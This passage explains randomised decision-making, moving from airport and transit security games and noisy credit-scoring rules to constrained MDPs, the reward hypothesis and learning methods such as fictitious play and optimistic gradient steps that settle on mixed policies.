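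The game isn't zero-sum, because an attacker may value the publicity even if the police catch him. In one illustration, the police lose 20 and the attacker gains 30 if an attack succeeds, while the police gain 5 and the attacker loses 10 if it is foiled. The attacker then expects to gain from attacking unless the police cover the target at least 75% of the time. With one team and two such targets, the police can cover each only 50% of the time. Unlike the auditor, who could make cheating unprofitable, they can only make an attack less likely to succeed.

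Before ARMOR, the police ran one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day and rotated its location in a fixed order that eventually repeated. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, collected the evidence that the new schedules were better:

- **In the model,** three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule did better than six that chose terminals with equal probability. This takes the experts' payoffs as correct and assumes that attackers best-respond.
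- **In the laboratory,** volunteers played a game in which they tried to steal gold that pirates were guarding. ARMOR's mixtures beat equal probabilities in every condition, from volunteers who saw nothing of the defence to those who knew it perfectly. Volunteers playing for small payments may not behave like terrorists, though.
- **At the airport,** seven stops in January 2009 turned up firearms and led to five arrests.

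The arrests are hard to interpret because a larger budget had also let the police run several checkpoints at once, and nobody knows how many weapons got past them. Officers had inspected 285,589 vehicles by January 2009, but that count measures effort, not safety. Taylor and colleagues think deterrence generally can't be measured directly, because it consists of attacks that didn't happen. Switching the system off on some days would allow a comparison, but they call that impractical at best and unethical at worst.

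The researchers also tested how much the answers depended on the inputs. Quadrupling the police's losses from successful attacks left the mixture unchanged with one or three checkpoints and altered it slightly with two. Changing how attackers break ties made little difference to the dog patrols. The researchers warn, however, that other changes to the payoffs could change the schedule arbitrarily.

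The Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on flights, had a much larger problem. US airlines operate about 29,000 flights a day, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Even 10 marshals and 100 flights allow more than 17 trillion assignments. IRIS, the program that Jain and colleagues built for the service, avoids listing them because the result of an attack depends only on whether a marshal was on that flight. The program can therefore work with the probability that each flight has a marshal, subject to rules that give each marshal a feasible tour and a way home. Officials also don't have to value flights one by one. They score features of flights instead, which in one test took 114 entries rather than 10,284.

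The independent evaluation that GAO mentions is classified and dates from July 2006, before the service began limited use of IRIS in October 2009, so it can't show whether IRIS helped. Good inputs are also hard to get. GAO's *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2016) found that the service had chosen its domestic priority areas by asking 30 experts for their intuitive perceptions of risk, without a risk assessment. The service has since acted on GAO's recommendation. A mixture that is optimal for the wrong payoffs may still leave the most dangerous flights thinly covered.

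### A trial on the Los Angeles Metro

Fare inspection is easier to evaluate because fare dodgers are common and inspectors can count them. The Los Angeles Metro had about 300,000 riders a day and no ticket barriers, and by one estimate it lost $5.6 million to fare evasion. In four of five early trials of fixed schedules, an arrest, citation or other interruption made officers miss a train, which often made the rest of the schedule useless.

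*Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) therefore models each patrol as an MDP, so the policy has an instruction for every place and time at which an officer might end up. Officers carried the policy on a smartphone. A trial over 21 weekdays compared these patrols with patrols that took each available action with equal probability.

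| | Game-theoretic patrols | Equal-probability patrols |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 11 | 10 |
| Passengers checked per 30 minutes | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Dodgers caught per 30 minutes | 15.52 | 9.55 |
| Dodgers caught per 100 passengers checked | 16.0 | 15.7 |
| Times officers chose to override the schedule | 0 | 8 |

The game-theoretic patrols caught 63% more people, and the difference was statistically significant even though officers could improve the other schedules with their own knowledge. But the catch rate per passenger was almost the same. Nearly all the improvement came from sending officers where there were more passengers to check.

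The trial was also too short to test commitment. Riders had no time to learn the probabilities and respond, so they behaved much like a fixed environment. In that case, simply stationing officers at the busiest places might have done as well or better, but Delle Fave and colleagues had no time to include that comparison. They expect such a policy to fail once riders learn where the officers stand, and suggest a trial of about a year to see how riders react.

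*Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014) reports a related exercise in which 80 officers in 23 teams carried out counterterrorism patrols at 10 stations, first on schedules written by people and then on game-theoretic ones. Observers rated the game-theoretic patrols higher on 11 of 12 questions about security. But the ratings measured how secure the stations seemed, and the officers had already had several hours of practice when those patrols began.

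### Adding noise to a scoring rule

A lender who publishes a scoring rule is also a leader, with applicants as followers. Suppose a loan is worth $100 to an applicant, faking one point on the score costs $3, and the lender wants to approve people whose true score is at least 600. If the lender approves every reported score of 600 or more, anyone whose true score is up to 33 points below 600 will fake the difference.

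The lender could instead approve at random, with a probability that rises steadily from 0 at 575 to 1 at 625. Each extra point then adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a loan, which is worth $2 to the applicant, but faking the point costs $3, so nobody fakes. A narrower band, from 590 to 610, makes each point worth $5, and applicants who can afford it fake all the way to 610.

| Published rule | True scores of those who fake | Mistaken decisions |
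|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 600 | 567 to 599 | approves everyone from 567 |
| Random between 590 and 610 | 577 to 609 | approves everyone from 577 |
| Random between 575 and 625 | nobody | a quarter of applicants in the band, if scores are evenly spread |
| Cutoff at 633 | 600 to 632 | none |

So a little noise may only change who fakes. In this example, noise stops faking if the value of the loan, multiplied by the steepest rise in approval probability per point, is less than the cost of faking a point. Noise unrelated to the score barely helps. If the lender ignored the score for 10% of applicants and decided those cases by coin toss, passing the 600 cutoff would be worth $90 instead of $100, and people would fake up to 30 points instead of 33.

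The high cutoff needs no randomness and classifies every applicant correctly, but qualified applicants with scores below 633 spend an average of about $50 each on faking. It also works only if everyone has the same faking costs. Someone who can fake a point for $2.50 can pass with a true score of 593, but would still have no reason to fake under the wide band.

Noise can increase faking when a fake has a flat price. Suppose a forged payslip costs $30 and adds 50 points. With the cutoff at 600, people with true scores from 550 to 599 buy one. With the wide band, almost everyone between 540 and 610 gains by buying one. Checking payslips at random would work better, as in the audit game. Noise also fails if applicants can try repeatedly. A score of 590 has a 30% chance of approval in the wide band, but five independent tries give an 83% chance of at least one approval. The lender should make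 one random draw per person and reuse it if they apply again.

### Keeping the promise

The announced audit rate keeps the contractor honest, but auditing an honest contractor costs 1 and finds nothing, so on any given day the auditor would rather skip the audit. A contractor who expects this will start cheating again. The lender has the same temptation, because once applicants report their true scores, it would rather approve everyone above 600 and nobody below.

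A concern for reputation may be enough. Suppose contractors would notice a skipped audit at once and never believe the auditor again. Skipping saves 1 today but raises the cost of every later job from 0.2 to 1. With a discount factor γ, the auditor should keep the promise if

0.8γ/(1 − γ) ≥ 1,

which means a γ of at least about 0.56. Most auditors are more patient than that. The difficulty is that contractors can't notice one missing audit when 80% of jobs have none. They can only compare the number of audits with the announced rate over many jobs.

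Removing the choice is safer. A city can pay for its audits in advance, so that skipping one saves nothing, or let an outside office draw the jobs and publish the list afterwards. Route Fifty's *LAX goes reliably random* (2008) reports that the program at the Los Angeles airport took away much of the officers' discretion over which cars to search, and employees who weren't used to searches began to face them. A policy's credibility still depends on whether the people on duty are willing to follow it. Officers at the airport could override ARMOR's schedules, but Taylor and colleagues found that in practice they didn't. On the Metro, officers overrode the equal-probability schedules on eight of ten days.

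### Misread probabilities and leaked schedules

A follower who doesn't trust the announcement, or never hears it, may judge from experience. Suppose each contractor looks at 20 past jobs and cheats if the auditor checked fewer than four. At a true rate of 21%, about 37% of contractors will see too few audits and cheat, and the city's cost rises from 0.21 to 3.12, worse than auditing everything. The auditor should raise the rate to about 44%, where fewer than 1% of contractors see too few audits and the cost is 0.48. Making the 21% rate public and believable would therefore cut the city's cost from 0.48 to 0.21.

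A leaked schedule does more damage, because contractors who know which jobs the auditor will check can cheat on all the others. If everyone has the list, a 20% rate costs 8.2. Even if only one contractor in ten has it, the average cost is 1, the same as auditing every job. The auditor should publish the rate but keep the selected jobs secret by drawing them as late as possible and telling few people. Jain and colleagues kept both of their programs on computers with no network connection.

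## Meeting limits on cost or risk in decisions over time

The auditor had to randomise because the contractor responded to the audit rate. A designer may have to randomise even when nobody responds, if the policy must keep an average cost within a limit. A robot may need to succeed often enough while using little energy, or a government may want to slow an epidemic without doing too much economic damage. These decisions are made over time, and early actions affect which states come up later. To apply the geometry of the guard's problem, we need to count how often a policy takes each action in each state.

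### Occupancy measures

An occupancy measure is this count, discounted over time. For each state and action, it is

The normalized discounted occupancy of a state-action pair is (1 − γ) × the sum, over *t* = 0, 1, 2, …, of γ*ᵗ* × (the probability of being in that state and taking that action at time *t*).

The factor 1 − γ makes all the entries add up to 1.

In an example from Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, an agent is either on the left or on the right. On the left it can stay or cross over, and on the right it can only stay. We can think of it as a robot whose work is on the right. If it starts on the left and γ is 0.9, three of its policies have these occupancy measures:

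| Policy on the left | Stay left | Cross | Stay right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross at once | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Toss a fair coin every turn | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 |

A policy's total discounted reward is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action, divided by 1 − γ. If the robot earns 1 for crossing and 1 for every turn on the right, crossing at once earns (0.10 + 0.90)/0.1 = 10.

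Some sets of numbers are impossible, because the robot can be in a state only if it started there or arrived there. As Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, set out, the entries for each state must satisfy

total for the state = (1 − γ) × probability of starting there + γ × frequency of moves that lead there,

where staying put counts as a move. For the coin-tossing robot, the total on the right is 0.9 × (0.09 + 0.82) = 0.82. These equations are linear, so together with the rule that no entry is negative they define a polytope.

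Every point in the polytope is the occupancy measure of some policy. Dividing each entry by the total for its state gives the policy's action probabilities in that state. The coin-tossing robot's entries on the left are 0.09 and 0.09, so it takes each action half the time there. Szepesvári uses this division to show that memory doesn't improve what a policy can achieve on average. For any policy that depends on the whole history, the division gives a policy that depends only on the current state and has the same occupancy measure.

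The corners of the polytope are deterministic policies. If a policy randomises in a state it visits, its point lies between the points of two policies that each make a fixed choice there, so it can't be a corner. For example, the coin-tossing robot's point is 1/11 of the way from crossing at once to always staying. The total reward is a weighted sum of a point's entries, so some corner maximises it for any reward function. An ordinary MDP therefore always has a deterministic optimal policy.

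### Adding a limit

In a constrained MDP, the designer maximises one reward subject to a limit on the total of another. The limit cuts off part of the polytope, which can create new corners that are not deterministic policies.

Szepesvári gives his agent two rewards that conflict when it crosses. Let us call them income and safety.

| Action | Income | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Stay left | 0 | 0 |
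| Cross | 1 | −1 |
| Stay right | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the average safety score must be at least 0. To keep the arithmetic short, put no weight on the future (γ = 0), so that only one turn counts, and let the robot start on the left with probability 0.8. If it stays left with probability *p* when it starts there, then

average income = 0.8(1 − *p*) + 0.2 = 1 − 0.8*p*,

average safety = −0.8(1 − *p*) + 0.2 = 0.8*p* − 0.6.

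| Policy on the left | Income | Safety | Meets the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cross | 1.0 | −0.6 | no |
| Stay 50% of the time | 0.6 | −0.2 | no |
| Stay 75% of the time | 0.4 | 0 | yes |
| Always stay | 0.2 | 0.2 | yes |

The limit requires *p* to be at least 0.75, and income falls as *p* rises, so 0.75 is the best value. Setting *p* to 0.75 earns twice as much as always staying, the only deterministic policy that meets the limit. If the chance of starting on the left were 51%, always crossing would still narrowly break the limit, and the best mixture would earn 0.98, compared with 0.49 for always staying.

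The best mixture depends on where the robot might have started. In an ordinary MDP, a robot on the left has the same best action however it got there. Here it may cross a quarter of the time only because the limit applies to an average that includes safer days, when it starts on the right. Such averaging is reasonable for a factory with a yearly cap on emissions, but not for a hospital with a maximum dose for each patient. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies a stricter limit, on the expected cost from each point onwards, whatever has happened so far. Under such a limit, safer days could not offset riskier ones, so a robot on the left would always have to stay.

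### Why the right price does not find the policy

The usual way to handle a limit is to add a penalty for breaking it, weighted by a multiplier λ. The robot then maximises a single reward, income + λ × safety. On the left, crossing earns 1 − λ and staying earns 0, so the argmax policy always crosses when λ is below 1 and always stays when λ is above 1. At λ = 0.99 the average safety score is −0.6, and at λ = 1.01 the average income is only 0.2.

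The correct multiplier is 1, the value an imaginary opponent would choose to make the robot's best total as low as possible. That total is 0.4, which is also the most the robot can earn within the limit. But with this multiplier, crossing and staying both add 0 to the total on the left, so every policy has the same total. A designer who knows the correct multiplier therefore knows how much the best policy earns, but not which policy it is. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm may return always crossing, which breaks the limit, or always staying, which gives up half the possible income.

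Szepesvári calls the belief that the right multiplier is enough "the scalarization fallacy". The guard's two sites tied in the same way against the attacker's best mixture. To tell the robot's policies apart, we can ask what happens if the opponent then changes λ:

- If the robot always crosses, the opponent can raise λ and make its total as low as they like.
- If it always stays, the opponent can lower λ to 0 and cut its total to 0.2.
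- If it stays 75% of the time, its average safety score is 0, so changing λ has no effect on its total of 0.4.

A designer who knows all the states and probabilities can avoid the problem by solving a linear program for the occupancy measure, with the limit as an extra constraint. The designer can also find the multiplier at which the best policies tie, then mix those policies to meet the limit exactly. Algorithms that learn the policy and the multiplier together may keep switching between the tied policies instead of settling on a mix.

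### How much randomising a limit requires

A policy needs little randomness to meet a limit. If any policy can meet a single limit, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state. With *n* limits, randomising in *n* states is enough. Szepesvári takes this result from Eitan Altman's textbook on constrained MDPs.

The linear program has one equation for each state and one more for each limit. If it has a solution, it has one with no more non-zero entries than equations. With 1,000 states and one limit, that solution has at most 1,001 non-zero entries. If the policy visits every state, each state needs at least one of these entries for the action taken there. That leaves at most one extra entry, so at most one state can have two actions.

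The limit makes a flat cut through the polytope, and each new corner is where the cut crosses an edge. Luo and Pappas prove that, for long-run average costs, a policy can reach any point on an edge by randomising only in the state where the policies at its two ends differ. If the objectives are not scored by a weighted sum, the best point may be in the middle of a face, and the policy may have to randomise in as many states as there are objectives.

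### Randomising once or at every step

A designer can mix two policies by choosing one at random at the start and keeping to it, or by randomising each time the agent reaches the state where they differ. The two methods usually require different probabilities.

Suppose a delivery drone spends each hour at its base either idle or loading for a trip. A trip then keeps it away for three hours and earns $12. A noise rule limits its time away to half of all hours on average. If it always leaves, it is away 75% of the time and earns $3 an hour. If it never leaves, it earns nothing. Giving the first policy a weight of 2/3 and the second a weight of 1/3 meets the limit exactly and earns $2 an hour.

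To get this result from a single draw, the drone should choose "always leave" with probability 2/3. But if it instead chose to leave with probability 2/3 in every hour at the base, it would be away for two hours for each hour there, or 67% of the time. The right hourly probability is 1/3. A drone that never leaves is at the base four times as often as one that always leaves, so it makes more of the decisions there. Luo and Pappas give the conversion as

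hourly probability of leaving = *b* × *f* / (*b* × *f* + (1 − *b*) × *g*),

where *b* is the weight on always leaving, and *f* and *g* are the shares of time at the base under always leaving and never leaving. Here that is (2/3 × 1/4) / (2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1) = 1/3.

The two methods have the same averages but give very different results for an individual drone. With a single draw, the drone has a two-thirds chance of being away 75% of the time for as long as it flies. With an hourly choice, its time away settles close to 50%. A single draw for each drone may still suit a large fleet if the noise rule applies to the fleet as a whole. It is a poor choice if a thief is watching, because the thief could learn which policy the drone had drawn after a day's observation. An hourly choice gives the thief no such information about the next hour.

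If nobody is watching, a fixed schedule also works, as it did for the guard. The drone can idle for two hours, load for one and fly for three, as long as it tracks how long it has been idle.

### Limits that apply every time

A limit on an average allows individual violations. When the robot stays left 75% of the time, its safety score is −1 on 20% of days, 0 on 60% and +1 on 20%. If the designer instead requires that the score never be negative, the robot must always stay.

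*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that when a limit must hold at all times on every run, some deterministic policy does as well as any randomised one. This is because a randomised policy can be treated as a lottery over deterministic ones. If the lottery never breaks the limit, neither does any policy it might draw, and at least one of those policies earns at least the lottery's average reward. That policy's actions may need to depend on the cost accumulated so far.

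Memory can also matter more than randomness when the designer wants to limit risk. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses another 0 or 1. Suppose the two chance results are equally likely and the designer subtracts a large penalty for variance in the total. An agent that remembers the first number can choose the opposite one and always finish with a total of 1. Without memory, the variance is at least 0.25, and randomising the second choice only increases it.

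### Finding a good deterministic policy

A designer may not want to randomise even when the limit is on an average. Szepesvári mentions a website that randomly chooses what each customer sees, which makes the result hard to explain or answer for. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random.

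Ruling out randomness makes the problem much harder to solve. Finding the best deterministic policy under a limit on an average is NP-hard, so a method that solved every case quickly would also give fast methods for a huge class of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Szepesvári shows the difficulty with the puzzle of finding a round trip that visits every town once.

Suppose there are four towns, γ is ½ and the agent earns 1 each time it leaves home. If it repeats a round trip through all four, it earns a discounted total of 1 + 1/16 + 1/256 + …, which is 16/15, or about 1.067. It earns 1.143 with a three-town loop, 1.333 with a two-town loop, and 1 if it never returns. If the designer sets both the minimum and the maximum at 16/15, a deterministic policy can meet them only by making the full round trip, so finding one means solving the puzzle. A mixture might meet them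 by averaging a three-town loop with a route that never returns, and a linear program can find such mixtures quickly.

Finding the exact best policy is difficult. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* gives a method that gets as close to it as the designer likes, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The method handles limits on expected cost and limits that must hold on every run.

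### The reward hypothesis

These results bear on a dispute about what reinforcement learning can express. In *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Taha quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2004 claim that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single reward. If Sutton is right, a designer who wants an agent to respect a limit only needs to find the right reward.

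The robot is a counterexample if the reward must be fixed and depend only on the current state and action. Every such reward has a deterministic optimal policy, but no deterministic policy is optimal for the robot. Zahavy and colleagues prove a similar result for goals defined by a convex function of the whole occupancy measure, such as exploring as evenly as possible. Suppose an agent should divide its time equally between two rooms. If the reward is higher in one room, the agent will always choose that room, and if the reward is equal in both, every policy is equally good. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) applies the argument to animals, which may do best by foraging only some of the time if they must keep their risk survivable.

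In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate set a more demanding test, in which the reward must rank all policies in the same order as the goal does. Their reason is that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the other policies matters too. They prove that a single reward can pass this test only if the goal amounts to a weighted sum of the original rewards. A goal with a limit therefore fails unless the limit makes no real difference, for example because every policy meets it. In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, they conclude that Sutton's claim is wrong.

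A defender of the hypothesis can reply that a limit is not a coherent goal. Bowling and colleagues prove that, on their reading, the hypothesis holds exactly when a person's preferences satisfy five conditions. One of these, independence, requires that if you prefer A to B, you still prefer A when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third option. The robot designer's preferences violate independence. The designer prefers always staying to always crossing, because always crossing is not allowed. But if each is mixed with "always stay" in the proportion 1 to 3, the preference reverses, because staying 75% of the time is allowed and earns more than always staying.

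This reply is persuasive if the limit is only a rough way of saying that safety matters. A designer who values a point of safety at 1 should use that value in the reward, and then has no reason to object if the robot always crosses. The reply is less persuasive if the limit is a legal cap, or if the designer chose a limit because they don't know how much a point of safety is worth.

The defender could also require only that the reward make one particular policy optimal. Skalse and Abate concede that some reward always does this if the policy is deterministic. A reward of 1 for the action the policy takes in each state and 0 for any other is enough. This doesn't work for the robot's mixture, because any reward that makes the mixture optimal also makes always staying and always crossing optimal.

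A third option is to give the agent more memory. Bowling and colleagues discuss a case from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) in which an agent must take different actions in two states, in either order. If both orders are optimal, each action is optimal in each state, so taking the same action twice is also optimal, which the designer doesn't want. Adding the agent's first action to its description of the second state solves this. Memory can also help with a limit on each run, since the agent can track how much of the limit it has used. But it can't turn a limit on the average across separate runs into a fixed reward, because a record of one run doesn't show what happens in the others.

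The reward can also change during training. Zahavy and colleagues have a second program keep adjusting the reward, and they prove that the average of the resulting policies approaches a solution. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can supply the policies, which is why their title says that reward is enough. Szepesvári thinks the reward hypothesis is too limiting for problems with constraints, but still recommends developing good methods for a single reward first, because a larger program can use them while it adjusts the multipliers.

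## Training an agent that ends up mixing

A designer who can write down every state, action and probability can find the right mixture with a linear program. Most designers can't do this, so they let an agent learn by trial and error. The agent's opponent may also be learning, and if the agent has to stay within a limit, the multiplier on that limit changes during training. An agent that only best-responds to these changes may never settle on a mixture.

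### Best-response cycles

Suppose the guard and the attacker each respond to the other's move of the night before, and both start at site 1.

| Night | Guard | Attacker | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | site 1 | site 1 | 0 |
| 2 | site 1 | site 2 | 1 |
| 3 | site 2 | site 2 | 0 |
| 4 | site 2 | site 1 | 3 |
| 5 | site 1 | site 1 | 0 |

Night 5 repeats night 1, so the cycle never ends. The guard loses an average of 1 a night, although the best mixture would keep the average loss to at most 0.75. The guard is at each site half the time over the cycle, but if it chose sites at random in those proportions, an attacker who knew that could cause an average loss of 1.5.

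A multiplier can take the place of the attacker. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated two-legged walker to move forward while keeping its height under a limit. A standard program adjusted the walker's policy and the multiplier together. Learning looked stable when averaged over several training runs, but within a single run the walker alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground, which met the limit but didn't move it forward. The designer would get whichever behaviour the walker had when training stopped.

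An established set of test problems had not exposed this fault because its limits were extreme enough to avoid the swings. When a limit is very strict or very loose, one objective dominates, and a policy trained on that objective alone is close to the best possible.

### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, each side best-responds to the other's whole record instead of its last move. Suppose the guard and the attacker both start at site 1 again, and an indifferent side repeats its last move. After night 5, the attacker has gone to site 1 once and to site 2 four times. Guarding site 1 on all five nights would have lost 4, and guarding site 2 would have lost 3, so the guard moves to site 2 on night 6.

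| Nights | Guard | Attacker | Loss per night | Guard's share of nights at site 1 so far | Worst-case loss of a guard who mixes in that proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | site 1 | site 1 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2–5 | site 1 | site 2 | 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 6–7 | site 2 | site 2 | 0 | 71% | 0.86 |
| 8–9 | site 2 | site 1 | 3 | 56% | 1.33 |
| 10–17 | site 1 | site 1 | 0 | 76% | 0.76 |
| 18–45 | site 1 | site 2 | 1 | 91% | 0.91 |

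The guard stays at each site for longer and longer stretches, but the overall share slowly settles. It ranges from 73% to 80% between nights 500 and 1,000, ending at 75.8%, which would guarantee a loss of at most 0.758. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these frequencies approach an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options. Garrido-Merchán adds that they also do when the players' interests are the same, but may cycle forever when interests conflict only partly.

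Only the guard's average behavior across nights settles. On any given night the guard follows a deterministic policy, and an attacker who knew that policy could cause a loss of 1 or 3. A designer who stopped training after 1,000 nights and deployed the latest policy would get a guard who never leaves site 1.

### No-regret learning

A player's regret is what it lost minus what it would have lost by repeating the best single choice against the same moves by the other side. In the four-night cycle, the guard loses 4. It would have lost 2 by always guarding site 1 against the same attacks, so its regret grows by 2 every four nights.

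A no-regret algorithm makes average regret per round approach zero, whatever the other side does. One example is multiplicative weights, which treats a player's options much as the randomised weighted majority algorithm treats its experts. Its total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so running it for four times as many rounds halves the bound on average regret.

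If both sides learn this way in a zero-sum game, their average policies approach an equilibrium. Suppose each side's average regret has fallen to 0.05, and let *L* be the guard's average loss so far.

1. The attacker could not have caused more than *L* + 0.05 by always going to one site. A guard who plays the average policy therefore has a worst-case loss of at most *L* + 0.05.
2. The guard could not have lost less than *L* − 0.05 by always making one choice. But against any mixture of attacks, some choice loses at most 0.75, so *L* is at most 0.80.
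3. The guard's average policy therefore guarantees a loss of at most 0.85.

This argument doesn't apply to the current policy. Garrido-Merchán ran multiplicative weights against itself in rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium is to play each option a third of the time. After 2,000 rounds, one player's probability of playing rock had drifted from 0.40 to 0.138. A designer who watched only the win rate would have missed the drift, because the two players were drifting together.

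Poker researchers extended the idea with counterfactual regret minimisation, which reduces regret separately at every decision point and weights the results so that the whole strategy improves. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm used a version of it in Libratus, their program that beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em.

### Deploying an average

The average is a single number in the guard's game, but in a large game each policy may be a neural network with millions of parameters. To play the average, the agent has to keep all the networks from training, draw one at random at the start of each game and use it until the end. Averaging the action probabilities at each decision would generally give the wrong result, for the same reason that the delivery drone needed different probabilities when it drew once than when it chose every hour.

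Such a mixture has another drawback besides storage. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that it meets a limit only on average over the draw, and the policy drawn may badly break the limit. A walker deployed this way might stand too tall for an entire run. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) similarly warns that good averages can hide large violations along the way.

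Neural fictitious self-play avoids storing every network by training a second network to imitate the agent's past behaviour. The agent deploys this second network, so the result depends on how accurately it imitates that behaviour.

Averaging the networks' parameters can give the wrong mixture, because a network's behaviour doesn't change in proportion to its parameters. Suppose a tiny network has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and guards site 1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*ab*)). With *a* = 3, it almost always guards site 1 if *b* = 3 and site 2 if *b* = −3. Using the first network three-quarters of the time and the second otherwise gives the right mixture, guarding site 1 about 75% of the time. Averaging their parameters in the same proportion gives *a* = 3 and *b* = 1.5, which guards site 1 99% of the time.

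Moskovitz and colleagues saw this failure in a small problem where an agent could take the rewarded action at most half the time. Averaging worked when the policy was stored as a table, but not when it was applied to a network's parameters. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) found that a moving average of a network's parameters consistently played better than the latest network. This is probably because the average gave most weight to recent networks, which behaved similarly, so it smoothed out small fluctuations. Parameter averaging may therefore improve a policy that has nearly settled, but it won't reliably turn opposite extremes into a mixture.

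For these reasons, researchers want the last policy itself to approach the solution, which they call last-iterate convergence.

### Minimax-Q

Minimax-Q, which Michael Littman introduced in 1994, can learn a mixed policy in small zero-sum games played over several states. Ordinary Q-learning estimates the long-run value of each action in each state and assumes the agent will choose the best one next time. Minimax-Q instead keeps an estimate for every combination of state, own action and opponent's action. To value the next state, it uses linear programming to solve the game defined by that state's estimates, whose solution can randomize over actions.

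Suppose the guard's game repeats every night and the discount factor is 0.9. The value of the whole series is 0.75/(1 − 0.9) = 7.5, of which 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75 comes after tonight. The table for tonight is then:

| | Attack at site 1 | Attack at site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guard site 1 | 6.75 | 7.75 |
| Guard site 2 | 9.75 | 6.75 |

Solving this table gives 75% at site 1 again. If the agent keeps trying every combination and gradually reduces the size of its updates, the estimates converge, and the latest table is enough to compute the policy. But the agent has to observe the state and the opponent's actions, and the tables quickly become too large for games like poker.

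### Optimistic gradient steps

Large systems usually learn by gradient steps, which are small changes in whichever direction currently improves the score. If the guard protects site 1 with probability *p* and the attacker goes there with probability *q*, the average loss is *p* + 3*q* − 4*pq*. The loss changes at a rate of 1 − 4*q* as *p* increases and 3 − 4*p* as *q* increases. Both rates are zero at the solution, where *p* is 0.75 and *q* is 0.25.

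Suppose training starts near the solution, at *p* = 0.80 and *q* = 0.25, and each side moves by 0.025 times its rate. The attacker starts to favour site 2, the guard follows, the attacker turns back to site 1, and so on. The two probabilities circle the solution, and each step takes them slightly further from it. After 200 steps the distance has grown from 0.05 to about 0.14. Smaller steps slow this drift but don't stop it.

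An optimistic step uses twice the current rate minus the previous one, which extrapolates the other side's movement and bends the path inwards. With the same step size, the distance after 200 steps falls to about 0.02. The last policy converges, and in a small problem each side needs to store only its previous rate.

Moskovitz and colleagues prove that both sides have to take optimistic steps, so a designer can't fix a constrained learner by changing only how it updates the multiplier. When networks learn from samples, the program also has to keep a copy of the previous value network to compare old and new estimates on the same data.

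With this method, the walker learned to move forward on its knees, which kept it low enough. This was a compromise within a single way of moving, not a random choice between walking and lying down. A policy trained with the multiplier fixed at an estimate of its best value did worse. Moskovitz and colleagues prove convergence for the mathematical problem underlying the method, but the evidence for large networks is experimental.

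Ding and colleagues also prove convergence rates for the last policy under two methods, one that uses optimistic steps and one that uses regularisation. They suggest tightening the limit slightly during training, so that a small remaining error doesn't break the real limit.

### Entropy-regularised self-play

Regularisation adds a term to the score to make training more stable. The usual choice is an entropy bonus, the same term that turns a best response into a softmax response.

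An entropy bonus helps with the robot that had to keep its average safety score at 0 or above. Without the bonus, staying and crossing tied at a multiplier of 1, so setting the multiplier couldn't determine the right mixture. With the bonus at a temperature of 0.1, the robot's single best policy at a multiplier of 1.11 is to stay 75% of the time. A slightly higher multiplier makes it stay slightly more often, so a program can adjust the multiplier gradually until the robot just meets the limit.

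Against an attacker, both sides have to learn. Softmax alone gave the guard no reliable protection, because the attacker's habits were fixed in the calculation. In self-play, an agent trains against a copy of itself or against another learner, so the attacker's probabilities adjust too. If both sides use softmax and the guard chooses only between the two sites, the probabilities are in balance at:

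| Temperature | Guard at site 1 | Guard's worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.9% | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 77.4% | 0.77 |
| 0.01 | 75.3% | 0.75 |

Each side also has to move slowly. If both jumped straight to their softmax responses at a temperature of 0.1, they would go round in circles much as before. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, describe a method called magnetic mirror descent that combines the two requirements. At each update, it maximises

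expected payoff − α × (distance from a reference policy) − (1/η) × (distance from the current policy).

If the reference policy chooses every action equally often, the first distance acts like an entropy bonus. The second distance keeps each update small. The designer lowers α during training to bring the result closer to the true equilibrium, then deploys the final network.

Lu and colleagues proved a new guarantee of this kind for constrained MDPs in October 2026. Their method adds an entropy bonus to the policy's score and a penalty that steadies the multipliers. Earlier methods often had to solve a whole decision problem before each change to the multipliers, or assumed that the agent might start in any state. The new method can take a single policy step between changes and doesn't need that assumption.

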